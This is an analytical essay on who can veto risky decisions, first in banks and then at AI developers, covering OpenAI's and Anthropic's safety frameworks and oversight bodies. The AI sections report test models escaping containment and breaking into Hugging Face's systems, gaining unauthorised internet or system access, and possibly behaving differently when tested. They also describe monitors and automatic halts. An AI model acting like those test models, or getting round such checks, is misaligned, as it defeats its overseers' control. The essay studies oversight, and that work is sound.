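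Next, the risk team and the investment planning department jointly built templates for dividing up the company's money. An engineer who wanted funds had to state what a programme would cost and how severe a risk it would reduce. The company then ranked its programmes by a "bang for the buck" index, the reduction in risk per dollar spent. Investment planners questioned the engineers' estimates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that rebuilding a substation costs $2 million and lowers the company's risk score by 10 points, while cutting back trees near power lines costs $500,000 and lowers it by 4. Cutting back trees lowers the score by 8 points per million dollars and rebuilding the substation lowers it by 5, so the trees come first. An engineer who disagrees can argue that the substation is more dangerous than the score implies or that the work could cost less. Both arguments use the template's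 terms, so the engineer now has a practical reason to learn them, which a consultant's report never provided.

By 2004 the engineers and top managers had become so skilled at these assessments that the company dissolved the investment planning department. It kept the method and the risk team, but the team held only 5 to 12 workshops in the later years of the study, compared with 40 to 50 earlier. Much as Abbott's work would suggest, the engineers had learned to do without the department that challenged their estimates. It was unclear who would now question an engineer who exaggerated a risk to win funding.

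Lewis kept making new tools. In 2008, during the financial crisis, his team started "black swan workshops" for unlikely events with severe effects, which the ordinary workshops tended to miss. Directors used a new template to assess how fast an underlying trend was moving and how well the company would withstand the event. The company used the conclusions in its disaster recovery plans.

Mikes paired Electroworks with a toymaker. The toymaker's chief risk officer, a former financial controller, found that other departments already handled most of the risks in the standard frameworks, so he took on strategy, the one area nobody covered systematically. His attempt at a scenario exercise in 2009 failed, but scenario planning became a regular part of the company's work from 2010.

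Both officers distrusted the abstract vocabulary of risk management standards. They learned the language of the business and added only a few terms, developed with the people who would use them. Managers ended up discussing risk without noticing that they had learned a new way of speaking. Neither officer asked for more formal authority. Both companies eventually moved the role lower in the reporting hierarchy, but Mikes found that the officers' influence did not change.

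That last finding is the strongest evidence in these cases that a shared vocabulary matters more than formal rank, but it may not carry over to a bank. An engineer at a power company usually wants to prevent a blackout as much as the risk officer does, and the engineer got funding by using the template. A trader may earn a bonus this year from a position that causes a loss three years later. A trader who understands the risk officer's terms can use them to make that position look safer.

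### Where risk managers draw the line around their work

A risk group can also build a vocabulary that mostly keeps other people out. In *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes (2011) compared two banks, which she called Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and added 53 interviews with risk staff at five others. She borrowed the term "boundary-work" from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who had studied how Victorian scientists separated their work from religion and engineering to win public support. Risk experts do something similar when they claim a question as theirs or decline to deal with it.

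At Fraser Bank, risk managers tried to measure more and more of what the bank did, even after internal crises led to criticism of their methods. Mikes called this attitude "quantitative enthusiasm". One important measure in banking was economic capital, an estimate of the largest loss a bank is likely to suffer. If the estimate is set at a 99% probability over one year, the bank should lose more than that in only one year out of a hundred. Risk managers can calculate economic capital for loans, trades and operational failures, then combine the results into a figure for the whole bank.

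A measure of capital at risk becomes a form of control once a bank divides each department's profit by it. For example, if the derivatives desk earns twice as much as the mortgage department but puts four times as much capital at risk, it earns half as much per dollar at risk.

| Department | Annual profit | Economic capital | Profit as a share of economic capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | £30m | £150m | 20% |
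| Derivatives | £60m | £600m | 10% |
| Derivatives, with a lower estimate of risk | £60m | £240m | 25% |

If the bank gives money and bonuses to the department with the higher return on capital, the risk managers' estimate of how much capital each one needs decides which grows. The derivatives desk wins if its estimate falls from £600 million to £240 million, even if its trades stay the same. Risk managers also judge how the departments' losses are related. If mortgages and derivatives would make their worst losses at the same time, the bank needs £150 million plus £600 million, or £750 million of capital. If their losses are unrelated and follow a bell curve, it needs the square root of 150² + 600², or about £618 million. Few people outside the risk department could check the assumption behind that £132 million difference.

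Goethebank's risk managers took another approach, which Mikes called "quantitative scepticism". They made basic measurements but did not try to combine everything into one figure. For strategic uncertainties that nobody could measure, they gave top managers alternative scenarios and opinions based on experience. They seem to have deliberately left the boundary between themselves and the rest of the bank blurred to influence managers in the business lines.

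The enthusiasts' approach was better at creating an independent group with recognised expertise, but those who followed it seemed to have little to contribute, or little wish to, when the bank discussed uncertainties that did not fit a model. The sceptics could join those discussions, but they lost some of the mystique of advanced calculation and some of their distinctness as a group. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes's study of 15 banks, describes a similar division, in which some chief risk officers acted as strategic advisers and others concentrated on models.

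Regulation favoured the enthusiasts. International rules at first required banks to hold capital against credit risk, the danger that borrowers will not repay. In 1996 regulators added market risk, the danger that prices will move, and later operational failures such as fraud. The accounting scholar Michael Power saw this as part of a cycle in which experts develop a measure and use it for control, a crisis exposes its faults, and the experts respond by measuring more. He feared that the cycle would extend measurement into areas that need human judgement. Goethebank faced the same general pressures but developed a different style, which suggests that the cycle is not inevitable.

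Outside pressure can therefore both strengthen a risk function and narrow it. In *Risk Management and Management Control Systems Integration in Banks*, Crawford and Nilsson (2018) followed a large European bank from 1993 to 2015 and distinguished technical, organisational and cognitive links between risk management and the way managers run the business. A regulator can require the technical link, such as a common database, and the organisational one, such as a committee. It would find the cognitive link much harder to require, because that link depends on whether managers think in the terms the database and the committee use. Crawford and Nilsson also warned that a bank's strategy and its regulators can pull risk management in different directions.

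### Does a stronger risk function reduce risk?

The field studies record risk managers' influence, but statistical studies of many banks come closer to measuring its results. After the crisis of 2007 to 2009, policymakers and academics often argued that traders on large performance bonuses had exploited weak internal controls while risk managers were powerless to restrain them. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) tested this argument on large American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks.

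They used public filings to build an index of the strength and independence of each company's risk function. The index included factors such as whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. The pay ratio is a sensible choice because paying the chief risk officer a twentieth of what the chief executive earns suggests that the officer has less influence.

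Companies with a high score in 2006 entered the crisis with fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives. They then had a smaller share of bad loans and a lower risk of extreme falls in their share price. Higher scores also went with lower risk over a longer period. The version published in 2013 extended the data to 1995–2010 and reached the same broad conclusion.

The association does not prove that strong risk functions caused the lower risk. Cautious directors might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, and the officer would get credit for their caution. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting cultural differences. But a board that becomes more cautious could change both the index and the investments in the same year. Causation can also run the other way, since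 a bank that plans to take more risk may hire a stronger risk officer to manage it. This would tend to hide a protective effect.

The index also could not measure what happened in meetings. Saxon and Anglo might have scored about the same, given their equal formal standing. If influence varies that much between banks with similar scores, the index measures influence only roughly, and the true association between influence and risk could be stronger than the study found.

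*The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016) reported that regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking around the turn of the century, and many banks appointed chief risk officers. Those banks' holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives then rose sharply. One explanation is that the risk experts wanted a secure place in the effort to raise shareholder value, and presented their methods as a way to do so. A risk officer with that aim looks for the best return for a given amount of measured risk, and new derivatives could look attractive on that basis. A later version of the study, covering 157 large American banks, added that trading managers may have policed themselves less once someone else was officially responsible for risk.

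The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem. Whether a bank has a chief risk officer is a weak measure, because a bank can create the post to satisfy a regulator. Ellul and Yerramilli's index also took account of seniority, pay and the board committee. But the studies differ on whether the risk officer's own goals are the right ones. An influential officer who wants to maximise returns on measured risk can lead a bank to take more of the risks its models underestimate. The wish to make risk officers partners in growth persists, and was the theme of Bayes Business School's *City firms see new look CROs as drivers of growth, research suggests*, published in January 2025.

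### Effective challenge and three failures

In April 2011 two American supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on the models that banks use to price assets and estimate losses. Its central principle was "effective challenge", which means that objective, informed people should examine a model critically, identify its limits and bring about appropriate changes. Even excellent criticism does not meet this standard if nobody acts on it.

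The guidance listed three requirements for effective challenge: incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have stronger incentives to challenge a model if they are separate from the people who built it and if their pay rewards good criticism. They must be competent enough to follow the mathematics, or they cannot find errors in it. Their influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and the support of senior managers. This list is close to an official description of a credible veto, with competence added. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office told smaller banks that they did not have to validate their models every year and could match the effort to their risks. The amount of challenge a bank must arrange therefore depends partly on its size.

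The supervisors were writing about models, but the same three needs help to explain why risk functions failed at banks in different positions. At HBOS, a British bank that Lloyds took over in January 2009 to save it from collapse, the risk function lacked incentives and competence. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that successive heads of risk had little experience of the work and knew that they were more likely to be promoted elsewhere in the bank. A risk manager who expects to work for the head of lending has a reason not to refuse loans. The risk function also had lower status than the lending divisions.

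HBOS had also dismissed its head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, in 2004. Moore later told Parliament that he had warned the bank about its sales culture and that it had replaced him with a sales manager. The accountancy firm KPMG investigated at the time and rejected his claim that he lost his job for challenging his superiors. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, other risk staff could infer from the choice of successor that the bank placed little value on experience in their field.

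Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, a firm that invested one family's fortune, could not cover its trading losses. Archegos had used contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares it had not bought, and it had put up little collateral. A law firm's report for the bank's board described large and persistent breaches of the limits on Archegos's positions. Business managers and risk staff both knew of the breaches, but neither group made Archegos reduce its positions or provide enough collateral. In the weeks before the collapse, the bank had proposed that Archegos post more collateral as its trades became riskier, and was still waiting for the firm to discuss the proposal.

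Traders and risk managers at Credit Suisse shared a vocabulary, used the same limits and received reports on the same breaches. But when a client can exceed a limit for months without consequence, everyone learns that the limit is negotiable. The breaches had become as routine as foam strikes at NASA. Better reports would probably have changed little, because nobody was using their authority to enforce the limits.

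Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, had nobody doing the job of chief risk officer from April 2022 until around the start of 2023. The bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Its risk problems began before the vacancy. It had bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it still had a chief risk officer, and had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk at various times since 2017.

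The Federal Reserve's review of the failure described a problem more central to the 2011 guidance. In April 2022 the bank's model showed that its exposure to rising interest rates was over the limit. The bank responded by changing the model to assume that depositors would leave their money in place for longer. This lowered the measured risk, but the bank still had the same bonds and deposits. Someone with enough knowledge to see that the new assumption was poorly supported, and enough standing to block it, could have forced the bank to deal with the bonds instead.

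## Who can stop a training run or a release at an AI developer?

Like Silicon Valley Bank, the companies that develop the most advanced AI set most of their own risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy on which model abilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the framework may require stronger protection against misuse before release.

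A reviewer at an AI developer might want to stop a training run, which produces a model, or a release, which gives customers access to the finished model. Much of the recent argument concerns reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards it for succeeding. During this training, the model may run programs and use the company's computers, so it can do harm before a reviewer with power only over releases can intervene.

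| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Company leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release |
| Anthropic, under its 2024–2026 rules | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust through the directors it elects |
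| Google DeepMind | Staff who draw up a response plan | One or more internal councils | Google's own compliance council, if the company chooses to involve it |

Google DeepMind's reviewers are the hardest to place on the scale of authority. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of the three companies, quotes Google DeepMind's commitment that when a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review and approve a response plan. The examples given are two councils inside Google DeepMind, one for advanced AI safety and one for responsibility and safety, and a trust and compliance council at Google. The commitment joins them with "and/or", so the company can apparently choose which of them must approve. That choice affects independence, because two of the councils belong to the organisation that built the model. The councils have more than an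 advisory role, but approving a response plan is a different power from stopping the training run while they deliberate.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI's rules are more specific. Under its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The advisory group is therefore guaranteed a hearing but has no veto. Its members are leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI did not name them when it published the April 2025 version of the framework, so outsiders could not tell how many were also responsible for delivering models.

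The board committee has more power, some of which comes from the actions of two state governments. In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting from a capped-profit company controlled by a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a business that has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law in those states, allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, has published a point-by-point account of how far OpenAI has complied.

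One concession requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. Another covers the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release. The committee's chair may sit only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the corporation's board meetings.

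On paper, this is a release veto that management cannot overrule, and OpenAI would have trouble quietly withdrawing it because two state attorneys general have the promise in writing. The committee's power over a training run is less certain. It oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models, and it is supposed to have a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security". The company could treat a decision to start a large training run as a research matter, and outsiders could not tell whether that broke the agreement.

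The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". Many other times, the committee asked for more information or data before its final review, and the wait for answers delayed the model. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

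Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that reviewers at an AI developer can hold up a release, and Not For Private Gain counts OpenAI as having complied with this part of the agreements. But in the passages the campaign quotes, Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted, and the requests may have come before the 2025 agreements. The committee "requested" the delays, so its right to insist on them was not tested. A company may always agree because it respects the committee, or because the committee asks only when it expects agreement. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee's requests for data may be more interesting, because a committee that asks questions is trying to do more than rubber-stamp.

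The committee may lack the capacity to ask these questions. It consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the corporation. By September 2026 the nonprofit had hired people to give away money but still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If the committee has no staff of its own, it must get most of its information about a model from the people who want to release it. NASA's safety staff had the same problem before 2003.

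The two boards also had the same members, apart from Kolter. The agreements give OpenAI until late October 2026 to designate a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and in September it had not done so. That summer it had added two directors to both boards, and each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties. The training may remind them to set aside shareholders' interests when they decide on safety, but the same people still discuss the company's revenue.

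### Who ordered the pauses of 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

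On 7 August, OpenAI separately announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Its Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability, even if the company never plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would therefore slow its work on Astra until it had the right safeguards.

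OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra was dangerous. The phrase "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to continue, as in the US Navy's submarine programme.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. The largest run restarted on 28 August.

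The second pause came about three weeks later, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. In late September OpenAI also scrapped the release of a new model, the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

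OpenAI presented the August pause as a company decision. Its announcement uses "we" throughout and credits no person or committee with the order. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained the measures to reporters. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the company's leadership, perhaps advised by the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has assigned the Safety and Security Committee to oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but there is no public sign that the committee ordered either pause.

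Senior managers probably made the decision to stop in the 2026 pauses, using a rule that safety staff had helped to put in place years earlier. That is different from a safety team's veto. When a chief executive decides to wait, the safety team may have persuaded everyone or may have had nothing to do with it. Outsiders can tell a veto from a management decision only when the safety team wants to stop and the chief executive wants to go on, and no public account of the pauses describes such a disagreement.

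The pauses still affect what builders should expect. OpenAI called the security work very costly and said it had delayed research. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company later described its pause of training and evaluation as a sacrifice against competitors. Employees can learn from this, as from the Windows halt of 2002, that management will accept expense and delay for safety at least some of the time. In the model of when builders ask for criteria, that raises *v*, the chance that a reviewer's objection stands. But an employee could also conclude that management stops work only after an embarrassing incident.

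The Preparedness Framework specified when OpenAI had to stop, but managers decided when they had done enough to restart. The 2025 version did not specify the safeguards a model at the Critical level would need, because OpenAI had planned to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising these safeguards and that the largest run had resumed before the update. A reviewer who objected to the restart would have had no written requirement to cite.

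The commitment to stop is also voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with Californian and European law, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. According to Not For Private Gain, the newer document omits the Preparedness Framework's duty to stop development at the Critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging dangers and safeguards. OpenAI could therefore have ignored the rule it followed in August without breaking the framework that California enforces.

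### A veto for each senior reviewer

During the September pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal way to decide on training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it wrote that structured safety documents should be compulsory before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants.

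According to the financial journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the team that wants to train a model first prepares the safety case, which has three parts. The first explains how the team will keep training from teaching bad behaviour. For example, the team may use AI agents to find tasks with faulty scoring that would let a model earn a high score by cheating. The team should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The second part covers containment, the barriers that keep the model inside its test environment. The third covers monitoring during the run.

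Another employee then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proposed training run is dangerous and that each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing and refusing. If any one reviewer can veto the run, the chance of stopping it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Under majority rule, at least two must refuse, and the chance falls to about 22%. Individual vetoes also stop more safe runs. If each reviewer independently refuses one safe run in twenty by mistake, the company loses about 14% of its safe runs.

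The 66% figure assumes that the reviewers judge independently, and they probably won't. They all read the same safety case, written by the training team, and want the company to have a good next model. If they make the same mistakes, three reviewers with vetoes will catch little more than one would. The dissenting report is the most promising remedy in the guidelines because it gives the reviewers a second account of the facts. It resembles the "effective challenge" that American bank supervisors ask for. Its value will depend on whether its author has enough time, access to the data and confidence that a harsh report won't damage their career.

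Many of the reviewers on the list come from research. Only the head of safety works mainly on safety, and OpenAI's safety teams had by then come to report through a vice president to the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. A research leader's veto is still useful, since a chief scientist may understand a strange result better than anyone. But a leader responsible for delivering the model is unlikely to veto it.

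OpenAI tried to deal with this through incentives, with a rule that senior leaders responsible for a training run should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and that both should count in their performance reviews. Microsoft made a similar change when it tied executives' bonuses to security. OpenAI's rule gives a research manager a personal reason to want a good safety case. It could also give the manager a reason to play down an incident if the company rewards leaders for having no problems to report rather than for finding them.

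Under the guidelines, OpenAI should also keep records of what its models do in a form that nobody can alter. The Safety and Security Committee should be able to see the safety cases, and auditors need enough access to check them. After a serious incident, employees can apply for the raw records of the model's behaviour. If OpenAI follows these rules, the committee will depend less on management's summaries. In late September, the company was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them.

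Some of OpenAI's newer rules take the decision to stop away from senior leaders altogether.

| Rule | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary | Safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the activity |
| September 2026 guidelines | A high-priority alert that nobody acknowledges within a set time | The run pauses automatically |
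| September 2026 guidelines | A new flaw that may invalidate a safety case | Staff start a prepared plan to pause every run that relied on it |
| November 2026 | Monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet | The job stops automatically |
| November 2026 | A halt order for a research job | A central system stops the model's output within 35 seconds |

The August rule is probably the most useful of these to an ordinary reviewer. After an alert, work should stop unless the teams can show that the danger isn't real, so the engineer on duty doesn't have to persuade anyone that it is. At Credit Suisse, by contrast, a breach of a limit had no effect unless somebody chose to act. But "expected to pause" doesn't guarantee a pause. If research managers react badly when an engineer halts an expensive run over a false alarm, that engineer and others on duty may hesitate to halt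 the next one.

The automatic rules avoid that problem for dangers that OpenAI can specify in advance. They resemble Google's safe libraries and have the same limits. Software can detect that a model has connected to the internet, but it will have more trouble detecting that a model has learned to behave well only when it recognises a test.

The November rules, summarised in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), divide a model's development and use into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to the public. Training takes place without an internet connection. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The first review is useful because a veto over release doesn't stop employees from using a model every day to write code and run experiments. Reviewing at each step also lets reviewers first see a model while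 it is still fairly easy to change.

A veto is less useful if the people who would advise its holder are afraid to speak. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote about it to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. The three wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time, including in their dealings with outside experts. They warned that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns because nobody knew what was permitted.

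The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and it doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed anyone for opposing a training run. But as at HBOS, the effect of the dismissals on other staff doesn't depend on the reason for them. Whoever has to write the next dissenting report at OpenAI may well think about these dismissals before writing it. The three researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would take little effort and remove some of the fear.

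### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic once went further than its competitors by promising to pause training under certain conditions. Its safety framework, the September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, originally used "if-then" commitments, which required Anthropic to put matching safeguards in place if a model crossed a certain threshold of dangerous ability. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a company post, explained that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress moved faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures.

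Such a rule helps a reviewer who wants a pause. The reviewer has to show only that the model crossed the threshold and that the safeguards are missing, without having to debate the wisdom of a pause with a chief executive who is worried about a competitor's next release.

The pre-2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of putting its rules into practice. The officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and the most serious cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff could report breaches anonymously. Sharing the decision gave the officer some power to block approval, though less than the law gives a European Qualified Person.

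The commitment had already become less strict by then. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the policy allowed Anthropic to reduce the risk by other means. The company also changed some requirements after finding them awkward. In 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, according to its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). The revised policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes the tests worse. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who set out to steal a model.

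Each of these changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them. They also show that Anthropic owned the requirements and could revise its policy whenever its own procedures allowed. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, legally needs its quality unit's approval to change a specification.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new policy relies on published Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all the models the company has deployed. An unofficial summary, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), described the rewrite as a response to practical challenges from more than two years of use.

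One of those challenges was measurement. A promise to stop at a threshold gives less protection than it seems to if nobody can test whether a model has reached it. The original policy called for a safety margin that would cover a sixfold increase in scale, but by October 2024 Anthropic had concluded that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

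OpenAI faced much the same uncertainty over Astra in August but made the opposite choice, treating the model as if it might have reached the Critical level. The two companies' thresholds covered different dangers, so neither decision proves the other wrong. But they show that poor measurement doesn't by itself justify dropping a commitment to stop, and a company can write the rule so that doubt counts in favour of stopping. Anthropic did respond in part, by publishing a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work.

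The other main argument against a unilateral pause is competition. If one careful company stops and the rest continue, it falls behind, and the most advanced models may end up with developers who care less about safety. OpenAI used this argument in late 2026 when it called for limits that several companies would adopt together. The argument has some merit, but it applies equally to a model that everyone inside the company thinks is dangerous, if another developer is about to build a similar one.

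The argument for keeping the commitment is its effect inside the company. In the battery example, builders asked for the safety group's criteria because they expected a veto to stand. A public promise to pause strengthens that expectation, since a chief executive who breaks it will have to justify the decision to employees, customers and the press. OpenAI's experience in August is some evidence for this. The company had written years earlier that it would stop at the Critical level, and when the time came it did pause some of its work. But its models had recently broken into another company's systems, so nobody can know whether it would have paused without the rule.

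Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still choose to pause. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April 2026, that it remains free to do so "in any circumstances in which" it deems a pause appropriate. Every company has that freedom, and it gives a reviewer no rule to invoke to require a pause. Anthropic's management can decide to wait, as OpenAI's did, and a safety team can try to persuade it to.

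In March 2026 Anthropic also published a revised policy on reporting breaches and protecting staff who report them. Employees can now raise an informal question about a possible breach without filing a full report. This should ease the kind of fear that Boeing's delegated engineers described, although looser rules also leave fewer breaches to report.

### The trustees who elect Anthropic's directors

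The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's board committee. It began with five trustees from fields such as national security and public policy, under arrangements that keep them from having any financial interest in the company. In 2023, Anthropic said it expected the trustees to elect a majority of its board within four years.

This power is broad but indirect. Trustees who thought a release reckless could not forbid it themselves, but they could choose directors who would, and those directors could also replace the chief executive. That might take months, whereas OpenAI's committee can halt a particular release under its agreements with the two states. A commenter on the 2023 post argued that directors could lawfully dismiss a chief executive for the public good even at great cost to shareholders, but doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in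 practice.

Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the trustees better information. They can request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the trustees' approval, and must brief the trustees regularly. This addresses the weakness that critics see in OpenAI's committee, because the trustees can now get an opinion from somebody who did not help build the model. It also gives the company a reason to write its reports more carefully. But a launch can still happen before a review is finished, because the revision did not give the trustees power to delay it.

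Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said its safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Under the 2023 version of its policy, a worried employee could have argued that the company was outrunning its safety procedures and had promised to stop if that happened. Under version 3.3, which took effect in May 2026, an employee could report a breach of the policy, but continuing to train was not necessarily a breach.

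## Where do AI safety staff set design requirements?

Anthropic's safety staff can no longer invoke a promise to pause training, but they have a detailed document on what the training should produce, as does OpenAI. These documents are the clearest design requirements at AI developers, because staff use them to create and grade the material that models learn from. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has also had rules that its researchers must follow when they train and test models.

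### Documents that describe the intended model

Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Amanda Askell, a member of its technical staff, told Axios in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that the company wrote it specifically for its model, Claude, to define Claude's ethos. Earlier versions listed separate rules. The January 2026 version also explains the reasons behind each principle so that Claude can apply it to unforeseen situations, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026).

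The constitution enters training largely through Claude itself. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude uses the text to invent conversations where it might be relevant, write suitable responses and rank possible ones. Future versions of Claude can then learn from this material. If a user wants a job reference that exaggerates a friend's experience, for example, Claude might draft several replies and rank them by how well they fit the constitution's principles on honesty and helpfulness. Changing a sentence about honesty may change the rankings in thousands of such examples, without anyone having to persuade each engineer. This comes close to authorship of tools, but someone still has to check that Claude read the sentence as its author intended.

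In an introduction reproduced in Briefly's *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the constitution "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and says it wants all other guidance and training to be consistent with it. This establishes which document prevails, but not who decides what it means in a disputed case. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline production models and does not necessarily apply to research models or models that only employees use. Such models can also do harm, as when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

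OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company published a first draft in May 2024, based partly on documents its staff already used (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). For a later version, it ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and examples of model behaviour. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI acknowledged that these studies did not yet reflect broad public opinion, though they led to some changes.

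The Model Spec contains hard rules, such as a ban on helping someone make a bomb, and defaults, such as tone, which users can change. It also has short examples of good and bad answers. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides the plan, and the bad answer first asks for an ethical justification, which breaks the rule on assuming good intentions. A lawyer and an engineer who disagree about "helpfulness" can discuss these two answers instead of the general term. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a "shared vocabulary" for staff in research, product, safety, legal and other departments. It adds that consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely.

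Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and dozens of people have written parts of the text. A "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. Safety staff therefore share ownership of these requirements with the departments that build and sell the product. OpenAI does not explain who decides if the approvers disagree.

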